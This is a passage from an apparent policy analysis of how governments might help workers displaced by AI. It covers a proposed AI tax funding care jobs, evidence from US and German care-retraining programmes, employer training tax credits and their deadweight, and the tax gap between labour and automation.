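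Companies would pay about 2% of the value of the tokens they process (the small units of text by which they meter AI use) or about 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is larger. Those rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and rise as it goes higher, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation. The bill's unemployment measure also counts people who have given up looking for work, but with ordinary unemployment at 4.0%, the starting rates would probably apply today.

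A new Work Protection Administration would award the money as grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits. Recipients would have to hire adults for at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage similar to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Permanent full-time jobs would have priority. Up to 20% of the fund each year could go to the federal retraining system.

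The benefits would be better than those of many care jobs, but the pay might not be. Wages need only meet the applicable minimums, so a grant could pay an aide little more than aides earn now. A displaced office worker would get a job and health insurance but still lose much of her former salary.

The tax would also raise modest sums at first. Each $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion, enough for about 55,000 jobs if each cost $55,000 a year with benefits and administration. A one-point rise in unemployment would put about 1.7 million people out of work. If AI revenue reached $500 billion and the tax rate had tripled to 9%, the tax would raise $45 billion, enough to employ about 820,000 people, or nearly half of those who had lost work.

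Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong. This overstates the link between revenue and unemployment, because AI companies could sell a great deal without causing mass job losses and would still pay the starting rates. But revenue would grow fastest when both AI sales and unemployment were high.

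Because the tax rate falls when unemployment does, the tax suits temporary work such as road repair better than it suits care. A woman of 85 who relies on a daily aide still needs one when unemployment is low, so permanent care jobs need funding that doesn't depend on a crisis. The tax also couldn't make up for the Medicaid cuts, since replacing $90 billion a year at the 3% rate would require about $3 trillion in annual AI revenue.

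Unions support the bill, including AFT, which represents teachers, and AFSCME, which represents public employees. By late August it had three cosponsors, all Democrats, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Anthropic's framework would instead pay displaced workers extra for moving into care when unemployment is very high. The extra pay would make low-paid care jobs more acceptable to these workers, but the policy would work only if public budgets had already created enough vacancies.

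### Care or construction

Casar's bill would fund both care and construction, and the split between them affects how many people it could employ. *Investing in Care* (Antonopoulos, Kim and colleagues, 2010) simulated American spending on early childhood programmes and home-based health care, and found that it would create about twice as many jobs as the same spending on infrastructure. *A Care-Led Recovery from Coronavirus* (De Henau and Himmelweit, 2020) estimated that in Britain, spending on care would create 2.7 times as many jobs as the same spending on construction. Most of the additional jobs would go to women, but men would also get about 10% more jobs from care spending.

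Both results come from models of how spending passes through the economy, not from actual programmes. The models assume that employers can find the extra staff. Care creates more jobs than construction in these models because most of the money goes on wages, whereas builders also have to buy materials and machinery.

Low pay also accounts for part of the advantage. Leaving aside benefits and overheads, $1 billion a year would employ about 27,900 aides at today's median wage, but only 18,200 at $55,000. Matching the office worker's old salary would mean about a third fewer jobs for the same money.

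## Retraining people for care work in the United States and Germany

New care jobs help displaced workers only if they can qualify for the ones that pay enough. The United States and Germany have both run large public programmes to train people for care work. The American programme led more people into health care but didn't raise their earnings. In Germany, unemployed people who trained in elderly care were much more likely than similar people to have a job a decade later, though this result doesn't come from a randomised trial.

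### The American grants

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG). Through these grants, the federal government funded 32 organisations in 23 states to train welfare recipients and other low-income adults for health-care occupations that were meant to pay well and be in demand.

From March 2013, local programmes used a lottery to decide which eligible applicants could take part. Abt Associates' *Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG 1.0) Impact Study* (2022) followed 13,802 of these applicants for six years. Their average age was 32, 89% were women, and most had children. They had earned about $9,300 in the year before they applied.

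Members of the control group could take any other course in the area, and most did. Those courses were similar to HPOG's in type, length and quality. HPOG mainly added more financial help and support during training.

The table compares the two groups at each follow-up. Effects marked with an asterisk could be zero.

| | 15–18 months | 3 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 68% had finished or were still training (control group: 60%) | 75% had finished training (63%) | 78% had earned a credential (70%) |
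| Work in health care | 11 percentage points higher | 12 points higher | 5 points higher (37% against 32%) |
| Earnings per quarter | $128 higher* | $42 higher* | $145 lower* |

The three-year figure for health-care work comes from an earlier report, the *Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG 1.0) Impact Study* (2019), published by ACF, the federal agency that ran the grants. The gap is smaller at six years partly because the definition was stricter. In the earlier surveys, people reported whether they worked in health care, so a hospital receptionist could count. At six years, Census Bureau staff classified each job, and only health-care occupations counted.

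### Why earnings didn't rise

Most of the courses were short. HPOG clearly increased the share of people with some credential, but not the share with one that takes a year or more to earn (35%, against 33% of the control group). Over six years, both groups spent the equivalent of about seven and a half months in full-time college.

A typical short course leads to work as a nursing assistant. Abt Associates found little sign that people moved from that job into better-paid nursing, though it is meant to be a first step towards it. During the last three years of the study, about a third of each group enrolled in any further training.

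The shift into health care was also too small to raise average earnings much. If the extra 5 people in every 100 who worked in health care each earned $1,500 more a quarter, average earnings across all 100 would rise by only $75, and the trial couldn't distinguish even a $128 difference from zero.

Longer qualifications seem to pay better. Litwok, Peck and Walton (2023), in *How Do the Impacts of Healthcare Training Vary with Credential Length?*, estimate that over the first two years HPOG raised earnings by about $2,000 a year more for people who completed long credentials than for those who didn't. But the lottery didn't decide who finished a long course, so some of that difference may be because the people who finished were better prepared to begin with. More credentials also don't guarantee higher pay. Among the related programmes in ACF's *Career Pathways Long-term Outcomes Study*, three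 had increased college credentials after six years but only one had raised earnings.

The government tried to correct the problem in a second round of grants, from 2015 to 2021, by judging programmes more on whether people completed long courses or several courses in sequence, but training patterns barely changed. Klerman, Judkins and colleagues (2022) found in *Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG 2.0) Short-Term Impact Report* that access to the second round raised educational progress by 16 percentage points and health-care employment by 4 points after 15 months, again with no detectable effect on earnings. However, 15 months is too early to judge the results for people who chose long courses.

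At three years, earnings seemed to rise more for better-prepared HPOG participants, but that difference had disappeared by six years. Results didn't vary consistently by age either. Office workers displaced by AI would usually start with more education than the average participant, but the trial doesn't show that this would give them a lasting advantage. It also provides little evidence about people who had held well-paid office jobs, because few participants had.

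### Short courses and full retraining in Germany

Germany's Federal Employment Agency pays for training when a caseworker decides that an unemployed person needs it to find work. In *Can the unemployed be trained to care for the elderly?*, Dauth and Lang (2019) studied 44,486 people covered by unemployment insurance who started elderly-care training between 2003 and 2015. Nearly two-thirds had never worked in care or a related occupation.

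About a third of the trainees retrained as elderly-care nurses, which normally takes three years of classes and work placements. These nurses give medication, and they have more responsibility and higher pay than assistants. The other trainees took shorter courses, ranging from two days on the basics to about a year for an assistant's qualification. Half of these courses lasted no more than 103 days, according to *Qualifizierung in der Altenpflege verbessert die Beschäftigungschancen* (Dauth and Lang, 2017), a summary in German. The average age was 43 on the short courses and 37 among those retraining as nurses.

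Dauth and Lang compared each trainee with 20 unemployed people who had been out of work for the same number of months and whose estimated likelihood of entering the training was closest to the trainee's. They estimated this likelihood from age, education, family, the last job and employer, and up to five years of work history.

The method has errors in both directions. About a fifth of the comparison group later took elderly-care training, which makes the training look less effective. But some people may have stopped looking for work while they waited for a retraining course to begin, which Dauth and Lang think inflates the effect of retraining by about 2 percentage points. Matching also can't fully account for how much someone wanted to work in care.

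A year after starting, people retraining as nurses were 24 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, because they were still studying. After the three-year training ended, they moved ahead by as much as 28 points, and they were still about 18 points ahead after 11 years. People on the short courses fell behind for only about four months. Their lead reached 23 points and was also about 18 points after 11 years. Among the short courses, those lasting about a year had the best long-term results, with a gain of 23 points after ten years.

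Short courses and retraining led to similar gains in employment, but this doesn't show that they work equally well, because the people who took short courses had weaker prospects to begin with. When Dauth and Lang compared nurses in retraining with similar people on short courses, retraining gave them a better chance of having a job from about the fourth year. The advantage was no longer clear after seven and a half years, but by then the comparison covered only a small group of early trainees.

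Retraining also kept far more people in the occupation. Ten years on, about half of everyone who had started it worked in elderly care, compared with 27% of those who had taken a short course. (Both figures are slightly too high, because the occupational category includes some social workers and counsellors.)

*Should the unemployed care for the elderly?* (Dauth and Lang, 2017), a longer version of the study, also looks at pay. Among people who would have had a job with or without training, retraining raised daily pay by about €4 in the fourth year and €11 by the tenth. Short courses didn't lead to better-paid jobs. In this version, retraining raised employment after ten years by 21 percentage points for women and 18 for men, while the 2019 paper describes the effects as very similar for both sexes. Neither version estimates effects separately by age.

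Part-time work held down trainees' annual earnings. Among those with jobs after ten years, 51% of the retrained people and 59% of those from short courses worked part-time. Some no doubt preferred it, but Dauth and Lang report that four in five unemployed elderly-care workers wanted full-time work, while only one in five vacancies was strictly full-time.

### What accounts for the different results

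The American trial measured the effect of HPOG's extra help, because 63% of the control group had completed a course of their own within three years. The German study comes closer to measuring the effect of the training itself, because most of its comparison group never trained in elderly care.

The trainees' chances of having work without the training differed even more between the two countries. In the American control group, 79% had some work six years later. In Germany, only 45% of the people matched with retraining participants had jobs after ten years, and 31% of those matched with people on short courses. A short course can therefore help a great deal if it gets someone into work who would otherwise have none, even at low pay, but it does little for someone who would soon have found a job that pays the same.

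An office worker who could find another job at $44,000 would lose money by becoming a nursing assistant, a job with median pay of $42,260. If she couldn't find office work, retraining as a nursing assistant might be the quickest way to earn a wage again.

Income during study also differed. In Germany the agency pays the fees, and people with unemployment insurance can generally keep drawing benefits while they train. HPOG participants were mostly unmarried, and 43% already had a job when they applied, so several years of full-time study would have been difficult for many.

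German retraining was open to people who had no vocational qualification or had been out of their original occupation for more than four years, according to Dauth and Lang. A qualified bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with software last month might not be eligible. A country copying the scheme for workers displaced by AI would need to admit people whose qualification has recently lost its value.

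Some of the German gains may also have been other workers' losses. Dauth and Lang assume that trainees didn't take jobs from other workers, because the industry was short of staff. That is reasonable for nurses, since there were only 37 unemployed elderly-care nurses for every 100 vacancies in 2013. But there were 715 unemployed assistants for every 100 assistant vacancies, so someone who had just finished a short course could easily have taken a job that an unemployed assistant would otherwise have got.

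Even nurses might face this problem if enough people retrained. Dauth and Lang cite research on American cities by Cortés and Pan, who found that for each foreign nurse who arrived, one or two fewer native nurses had jobs ten years later. The German programme was too small to test this. In 2015, people it had trained over the previous 12 years made up about 5% of the elderly-care workforce, or roughly 30,000 workers.

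### How long nursing study takes to pay off at 45

Suppose a 45-year-old American loses a $55,000 office job and could immediately take another at $44,000. Instead she studies full-time to become a registered nurse. The course takes two years, or three if she first needs science credits. She pays $6,000 a year in fees and earns nothing while studying, then starts at $80,000 as a nurse.

Each year of study costs her $50,000 in fees and lost pay, so the total is $100,000 for two years or $150,000 for three. As a nurse, she earns $36,000 a year more than she would have in the office job she could have taken. The table shows how many years she must work as a nurse to recover the cost, with one assumption changed at a time. It excludes taxes and future pay rises.

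| Assumption | Two-year course | Three-year course |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| She works four days a week as a nurse, for $64,000 | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| She could have found another office job at $55,000 | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |
| She would have been out of work for the first year anyway | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| The state pays her half her old salary while she studies | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

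In the basic case, she breaks even shortly before she turns 50 with the two-year course and at 52 with the three-year course. Discounting future money at 5% a year delays this by less than a year for either course. Break-even could come much later if several assumptions are wrong at once. If she could have found another $55,000 job and works only four days a week as a nurse, the three-year course takes 20 years to pay off, by which time she would be 68.

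She might also drop out, as about 15% of the Germans retraining as nurses did. If she left halfway through the three-year course, she would have spent $75,000 without getting a licence.

The German data allow a rougher calculation based on actual earnings, including those of dropouts and people out of work. People in retraining earned about €14.50 a day less than their matches after one year and after two, €9 less after three, and about €20 more from the fourth year. If each figure holds for the whole year, they lost about €14,000 in total and recovered it five years after starting, or two years after the course normally ends. They lost only about €5,300 in the first year because so few of their matches had jobs, whereas the American office worker would give up $44,000.

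## Tax breaks for firms that train their workers

Workers trained by their employer keep their wages while they learn, and the training can begin before a layoff. By contrast, an office worker who gives up a $44,000 job to study nursing loses her pay until she qualifies. In the late 1990s, the Netherlands tried to encourage employer training with a tax deduction for firms that trained workers aged 40 or over. Members of Congress now propose tax credits and grants for American employers whose staff need new skills because of AI.

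### Why firms may train too little

A firm that teaches a widely useful skill may lose the worker, and the benefit of the training, to a rival. Suppose a $5,000 course makes a worker $2,000 a year more productive for four years. The course produces $8,000 of value, which is more than it costs. But if the firm expects her to leave after two years, it would gain only $4,000 and won't pay for the course. A 30% tax credit would cut the firm's cost to $3,500, making the course worth paying for.

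Firms may also invest too little in skills that are useful only to them, because once a firm has paid for the training, the worker can demand a raise, knowing that a replacement would need the same course. Leuven and Oosterbeek (2000), in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, give both reasons for underinvestment and add that training becomes less common as workers get older.

A credit also pays firms that don't need it. An employer whose staff rarely leave would expect to gain the full $8,000, so it would buy the course anyway. It would still collect $1,500, because the tax office can't tell which firms would have bought the course without the credit.

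### The Dutch deduction for workers aged 40 and over

From January 1998, Dutch firms could deduct more than they had spent on training. For every 100 guilders spent, a typical firm could deduct 120 from its taxable profit, or 160 if the trainee was 40 or older. With profits taxed at 35%, a 100-guilder course cost the firm 58 guilders after tax for a 39-year-old and 44 for a 40-year-old, which is about a quarter less. The extra deductions covered only formal courses relevant to the worker's current job, so they didn't support retraining for another occupation. They also excluded the wages firms paid during training.

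Leuven and Oosterbeek used a late-1999 survey that asked workers whether they had taken any work-related training in the previous 12 months. Among 41-year-olds, 54.7% had, compared with 37.7% of 39-year-olds. In 1994, before the law, there was no such gap. The deduction therefore seemed to have raised training by 17 percentage points.

But the law also gave firms a reason to train 39-year-olds less. They could wait for the worker's 40th birthday or send an older colleague instead. Suppose 50 of every 100 workers at each age would normally take a course, and firms postpone eight of the courses for 39-year-olds until those workers are 41. The training rate falls to 42% at age 39 and rises to 58% at age 41, a gap of 16 points, even though firms provide no additional courses.

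To separate postponed courses from additional ones, Leuven and Oosterbeek estimated how many people would have trained in 1999 without the deduction. They added 18.5 percentage points to the 1994 training rate at each age. This was the rise among workers aged 25 to 30, who they assumed were too young to be affected by the deduction.

| Age | Trained in 1994 | Expected in 1999 without the deduction | Actual rate in 1999 | Difference |
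|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 42.4% | 60.9% | 37.7% | −23 points |
| 41 | 39.3% | 57.8% | 54.7% | −3 points (could be zero) |

Almost the whole gap arose because workers just under 40 received unusually little training. The published version, *Evaluating the effect of tax deductions on training* (2004), attributes this mainly to firms postponing training until workers turned 40. The postponed courses should eventually raise the training rate among people over 40, but that hadn't happened by 1999. Leuven and Oosterbeek suggest that firms hadn't had time to catch up, since the law was less than two years old.

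The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the 1999 comparison of 39- and 41-year-olds includes only 204 people. The shortfall among the under-40s shrinks to about 9 points, and could be zero, when everyone from 35 to 45 is included. But no version of the comparison showed a clear rise in training among older workers. The study also did not find that training raised wages, though that estimate is very imprecise and covers only the first year or so.

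### Three American bills

The three bills differ in whom they would help and in how much they would ask of employers.

| | AI Workforce Training Act | National Workforce Transition Fund Act | SKILL Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Sam Liccardo (Democrat) |
| What an employer gets | Tax credit for 30% of costs, up to $2,500 per worker a year | Grant, with no amount set in the bill | Tax credit of $2,500 per graduate, plus $2,500 for each one it hires |
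| Who can benefit | Any employee | Employees whose jobs the employer expects AI to affect materially | Students on approved courses, including displaced workers |
| What the money supports | AI courses, in-house AI training and wages during courses | Paid training, credentials, redeployment, job placement and wage support | Public college courses and apprenticeships of up to two years |

The AI Workforce Training Act (2026) has the loosest rules. It would cover accredited courses in subjects such as prompt engineering and data literacy, as well as in-house training, which wouldn't need accreditation. A firm that bought an AI tool could claim 30% of the cost of teaching its staff to use it, which it would have to do anyway. A firm that retrained a claims clerk as an electrician would get nothing. The credit would also do little for a loss-making firm with no income tax to pay, although such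 a firm may be closer to layoffs than a profitable one.

Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund Act (2026) would require much more of employers. To get a grant from a state or local workforce board, a firm would have to explain how AI is changing its staffing and how it will put retention, redeployment or "responsible transitioning" ahead of layoffs. It would also have to sign an agreement with the Labor Secretary that sets targets, pay standards for redeployed workers and terms for recovering the money if the firm breaks the rules. But the employer decides whose jobs AI will affect, so it could list people it never intended to dismiss.

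Warner's fund would also support other services, including individual training accounts. Workers would not have to prove that AI was the main cause of their difficulties, which would avoid the worst problem of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The Labor Department would instead use data on benefit claims, wages and hiring to decide which groups get priority. The money would come from ending an immediate tax write-off for AI data centres, and the fund would close after five years.

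Liccardo's SKILL Act (2026) would reward employers for helping public colleges train people who may not yet work for them. A firm could qualify by helping to design a course, offering internships or donating equipment. Liccardo's office argues in *The SKILL Act* that employers with "skin in the game" will make sure the courses are effective. But the credit depends on the number of graduates, regardless of how much the firm contributed. A company that helped revise the curriculum for a course with 100 graduates could seek $250,000 without hiring any of them, though the state could award it less.

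The hiring payment is better designed because the firm gets it only if someone ends up in a full-time job. The bill would cap the credits at $500 million a year from 2027 to 2031. If employers hired every graduate and claimed the full $5,000 for each, the capped amount would cover 100,000 people a year. The scheme resembles sector-based training, but it wouldn't require the screening and job placement that the successful programmes provided.

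None of the three bills has got beyond a committee. The AI Workforce Training Act gained its fourth cosponsor on 20 July, and PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Workforce Training Act*, lists no votes on it. Warner introduced his bill on 21 July. PolicySoup, another tracker, lists it with the Senate Finance Committee, and PolicyRisk shows no cosponsors. Liccardo introduced his bill on 24 June, and it went to the House Ways and Means Committee, according to WTFVote's *SKILL Act*. Like Casar's bill, all three will lapse in early January unless they pass first.

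### What an additional trainee costs

Britain's Employer Training Pilots give an idea of how high deadweight can be. In the early 2000s, the government offered free or subsidised courses for employees without a basic school-level qualification and compensated employers for giving them paid time off. By November 2005, more than 220,000 people had signed up.

*The Impact of the Employer Training Pilots on the Take-up of Training* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2005) compared employers in the pilot areas with employers in similar areas that had no pilot. About 4% of eligible employers joined in the first year, but the pilots raised the share providing the kind of training they covered by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. About 85 to 90% of the training was therefore deadweight, meaning that employers would have provided it without the pilots.

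The estimate is imprecise, and deadweight could have been anywhere from 65% to 100%. But most participating employers told other researchers that they would have provided the training anyway. A later paper, *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (2011), by Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, still found no clear increase in training over the first three years.

To find the cost of one additional trainee, divide the average credit by the share of training that is additional:

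cost per additional trainee = credit ÷ (1 − deadweight)

The table applies this to the AI Workforce Training Act. A firm would get a $1,500 credit for a $5,000 course and would reach the $2,500 limit by spending about $8,300 on one worker.

| Deadweight | Cost per additional trainee with a $1,500 credit | With a $2,500 credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| 50% | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 65% | $4,300 | $7,100 |
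| 85% | $10,000 | $16,700 |
| 90% | $15,000 | $25,000 |

If firms would have paid for more than 70% of the subsidized training anyway, a 30% credit costs the government more per additional trainee than the course itself. At 85%, the government would spend $10,000 for each additional person trained on a $5,000 course. The net cost would be about a fifth lower, because firms couldn't also deduct the part of their spending that the credit covers.

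Deadweight on AI courses could be as high as in the British pilots, because many firms will teach staff to use AI whether or not they get a credit. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 employees would have taken a course anyway, and with the credit 50 do. The firm claims for all 50, so deadweight is 80% and each of the ten additional trainees costs the government $7,500.

### Grants and levies

Direct grants let officials choose which projects to fund, but they haven't reliably produced more training. Britain's Employer Ownership of Skills pilot gave firms direct access to public training money between 2012 and 2017. The official *Evaluation of the Employer Ownership of Skills Pilot, Round 1* found no significant increase in the number of staff trained or in trainees' pay a year after they finished. Jude Burke wrote in the trade newspaper FE Week that this was partly because the money went to employers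 who already trained their staff. Two earlier British funds kept up the amount of training but didn't significantly raise what employers invested in it, according to *Employer Investment Fund (EIF) and Growth and Innovation Fund (GIF)*, by Ipsos MORI and the Institute for Employment Studies.

These results suggest that Warner's grants could also pay for training that firms would have funded anyway. His bill requires the money to add to existing spending, including spending by employers, but officials would still have to judge what a firm would have spent without the grant.

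Training inside firms may be worth having. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, found that it tends to produce better results than classroom courses. But getting firms to provide more of it is difficult.

A training levy deals with poaching more directly. Under a 1% levy, a firm with a $10 million payroll would pay $100,000 and could claim it back by spending that much on approved courses. A rival with the same payroll that hired trained workers without training any would lose its $100,000. But a firm that already spends $150,000 on training would get its refund without doing any more training.

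A levy on employers raises money for training but doesn't guarantee more trainees. England has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy since 2017. The number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter in the first full year, though the government changed other apprenticeship rules around the same time.

### Does learning to use AI protect a job?

AI training can make a worker more valuable while reducing the number of workers a firm needs. If ten people each handle 100 insurance claims a week, and training raises that to 125, eight people can do the same work. All ten will keep their jobs only if the firm gets 250 more claims a week or has other work for two of them. If the firm trains only some of the team, the untrained workers will probably lose their jobs first.

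Evidence on whether training helps people find a new job comes mostly from younger people. In a British experiment by the economist Nick Drydakis, researchers sent employers fake applications from 21-year-old graduates. Applications that listed a course on AI in business got more interviews and better pay offers, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site. An employer might give much less weight to a short AI course taken by a 50-year-old with decades of work experience.

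A recent AI certificate might help older applicants more than younger ones by countering some of recruiters' beliefs about age. Van Borm, Burn and Baert (2019), in *What Does a Job Candidate's Age Signal to Employers?*, asked recruiters to judge fictional candidates. The recruiters took older age as a sign of weaker technological skill, less flexibility and less ability to learn, and these beliefs explained about 41% of the effect of age on the chance of an interview. The experiment didn't test whether a certificate would counter them. Among people in public retraining, those who prepared for AI-intensive occupations gained less than those who prepared for other work.

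### Rules that would reach workers at risk

Paying only for increases in training can reduce deadweight, which is money spent subsidising training that firms would have provided anyway. The Investing in American Workers Act, which Senator Warner and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in December 2025, would give employers a credit worth 20% of any increase in spending on training for workers who earn $96,000 or less (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Congressman Krishnamoorthi, Senator Warner Introduce Bill to Help Workers Adapt*, 2025). The increase would be measured against the firm's average over the previous three years, according to Congress.wiki, which summarises bills.

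A firm that raised its spending from $100,000 a year to $120,000 would get $4,000, whereas a 30% credit on all its spending would cost $36,000. But higher spending raises the average against which later increases are measured, so if the firm kept spending $120,000, its credit would fall to about $2,700 in the second year, $1,300 in the third and nothing in the fourth. A growing firm could also collect the credit for increases it had already planned.

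The $96,000 limit would direct money towards clerical staff, but it would exclude many programmers and managers whose work is also exposed to AI. Basing the credit on age instead would favour mid-career workers, but the credit would need to rise gradually so that firms had little reason to delay training. Under the Dutch rule, a firm would have gained $700 by delaying a $5,000 course until the worker turned 40. If the credit rose by one percentage point with each year of age, the firm would gain only $50 by waiting a year. Giving the tax break to workers instead of firms may miss those on low pay, since *Using Tax Deductions to Promote Lifelong Learning* (2017) found that single people with low incomes didn't respond to a Dutch deduction for their own study costs.

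Workers in shrinking occupations need training for different work, and their employers have little reason to pay for it unless they have other vacancies to fill. A hospital that automates its billing might retrain the clerks as practical nurses, because it needs nurses. But many American hospitals are charities that pay no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit is worth nothing to them. The Investing in American Workers Act would let eligible tax-exempt employers claim its training credit against their payroll taxes. The bill is still in committee.

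## How taxes favour machines over workers, and proposals to tax AI use

Training credits make it cheaper for a firm to keep its workers, but most of the American tax system favours machines. Employers and workers pay tax on wages, while firms can buy equipment and software nearly tax-free. Some economists want the two taxed at more equal rates, and several members of Congress want to tax AI and spend the money on displaced workers.

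### A clerk and a program at the same cost

Suppose an insurer can use either a clerk on a $60,000 salary or software to process claims. The clerk takes home $49,410 after tax. The software also costs $49,410 a year, including its price spread over its useful life and the return its investors could have earned elsewhere. Without taxes, the insurer would have no reason to prefer either.

| | Clerk | Software |
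|---|---|---|
| What the clerk, or the software's makers and investors, receive | $49,410 | $49,410 |
| Clerk's income tax, at an average of 10% | $6,000 | – |
| Clerk's payroll tax, at 7.65% | $4,590 | – |
| Employer's payroll tax, at 7.65% | $4,590 | – |
| Yearly cost to the insurer | $64,590 | $49,410 |

The tax on the insurer's profits doesn't change the comparison, because the insurer can deduct the full cost of either wages or software straight away. This is the normal rule for wages, but for software it depends on full expensing, which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of an asset in the year it buys it.

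Full expensing, which lets a firm deduct the full price of an investment at once, removes the tax on an ordinary return. If a $100,000 program brings in $110,000 a year later, the return before tax is 10%. At a 21% profits tax, the immediate deduction saves the firm $21,000, so it invests only $79,000 of its own money. A year later it pays $23,100 in tax and keeps $86,900, which is the same 10% return. If it had to wait a year to deduct the price, it would owe $2,100 on a $10,000 profit and its return would fall to 7.9%.

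The difference in tax can make wasteful automation profitable. If the software cost $60,000 a year, far more than the clerk's take-home pay, the insurer would still save $4,590 by replacing her. While she was out of work, the government would lose $15,180 a year in tax, more than three times the insurer's saving.

Most firms rent AI and can deduct the subscription fees at once under ordinary tax rules. Full expensing mainly helps data-centre owners, who may or may not pass the saving on to customers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) counts fast write-offs among the tax breaks that help fund the AI boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025.

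### Effective tax rates on labour, equipment and software

The effective tax rate on labour is the share of an employer's cost that the worker doesn't get, which is 23.5% in the clerk's case. The rate on capital is the share of an investment's return that goes in tax. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate the rate on labour at 25.5%. They estimate that the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous write-offs account for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

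The estimate of the tax rate on labour combines the 15.3% payroll tax with the roughly 10% average income tax paid by people below the top 5% of earners. It also includes part of employers' spending on health insurance and pensions as a loss, because workers seem to value a dollar of these benefits at only about 65 cents. Adding the welfare and disability payments that people give up when they work would raise the rate to 33.5%.

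To calculate the tax rate on capital, Acemoglu and his co-authors first worked out what the write-offs for each kind of asset were worth at the time of purchase. They then factored in the taxes that companies and their investors actually pay, which are often below the official rates. They repeated this for different kinds of business and for investments financed by shares or by loans, and averaged the results, weighted by how much firms invested in each way. The rate can fall below zero when a company borrows to invest, because it can deduct the interest as well as the cost of the asset. If the corporate tax rate is 21% and lenders pay about 17% tax on the interest they receive, a loan-financed investment that is written off in full immediately gets a subsidy of roughly 4%.

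The 2017 law allowed full expensing only until 2022, after which the share firms could deduct at once began to shrink. The July 2025 budget law permanently restored full expensing for equipment and most purchased software. It also let firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses an official estimate of 6% for the current effective tax rate on equipment, close to the 5% that Acemoglu and his co-authors found for the period after 2017.

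These figures may somewhat overstate the tax gap between labour and capital. Paying payroll taxes entitles workers to Social Security and Medicare, so a worker who values those benefits loses less than the full 15.3%. But no plausible adjustment for these benefits would bring the tax on labour down to 6%.

### The case for more equal rates

In the model Acemoglu and colleagues use, the best tax rates depend partly on how much less people work or save when taxes rise. They treat the two responses as about equally strong, which by itself would justify similar rates on labour and capital. They then lower the rate on labour because losing a job does lasting damage to a worker's earnings. They set this damage at 15%, the middle of a range of estimates that includes Davis and von Wachter's.

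The result is a tax of about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to those rates from the system of the 2010s would raise employment by about 4%, but would raise overall welfare by the equivalent of only 0.4% of consumption. Many economic models assume that saving responds far more strongly to taxes than assumed here, in which case a high tax on capital would do more harm. The finding that labour is taxed too heavily still holds if saving responds moderately more strongly, but not if the response is unlimited.

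If lawmakers won't change the main tax rates, the model's results support a separate tax of about 10% on automation. Firms would then replace workers only where doing so cut costs by more than 10%. This would discourage what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so automation", which displaces workers while barely improving productivity. In the model, employment would rise by 1.1% and output would fall by 0.1%.

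An automation tax applies only to machines that replace people, while a higher tax on all capital would also make workers' own tools more expensive. In one version of the model, the government does best by taxing automation and slightly lowering the tax on other uses of capital. To do this, officials need to know which machines replace people.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, objects that this argument overlooks what workers do after a machine takes over their task. A cashier replaced by self-checkout, for example, can do other useful work. This objection holds if she quickly finds a job at similar pay, but experienced workers often don't.

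### When the United States made write-offs faster

*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) found that employment in American manufacturing rose where tax breaks for equipment were most generous, which suggests that cheaper capital did not mainly replace workers. From 2001, Congress let firms deduct part of the cost of equipment immediately. Plants gained more from this if the older rules had made them write off their equipment more slowly. The study compared the third of plants that gained most with the rest, between 1997 and 2011.

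Compared with the other plants, those that gained most increased investment by 15.8% and had 9.5% higher employment by 2011. The number of production workers rose by 11.5% and other staff by 8.1%. Cheaper equipment had lowered costs, so the plants produced more and needed more equipment and workers.

This is strong evidence against the idea that subsidised equipment usually destroys factory jobs. It conflicts less with the case for equal rates, since Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that cutting taxes on labour would have raised employment much more than the capital tax cuts did. The Treasury expected the 2017 version of the tax break to cost $285 billion over ten years, about six times the yearly cost of the basic wage insurance plan.

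The findings are less reassuring for mid-career office workers. Curtis and colleagues estimate that lower costs alone would have raised the use of every input by 10%. Production jobs grew by more than that, which suggests that the equipment complemented production workers. Other jobs grew by less, which suggests that it replaced some of that work. Average pay didn't rise, and the plants' workforces became younger and less educated. Claims software also may not need an operator the way a stamping press does.

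The comparison measures how one group of plants did relative to another, so it can't show how many jobs the policy added to the whole economy. Some of the growth may have come from workers who would otherwise have taken jobs elsewhere.

### South Korea's cut in its automation credit

In 2017, South Korea decided to reduce a tax credit for firms that bought equipment to raise productivity, and the change took effect in 2018. The credit fell from 3% to 1% for large firms and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized firms, but stayed at 7% for small firms, according to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025). ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that opposes robot taxes, instead describes a cut from 7% to 3% for large firms.

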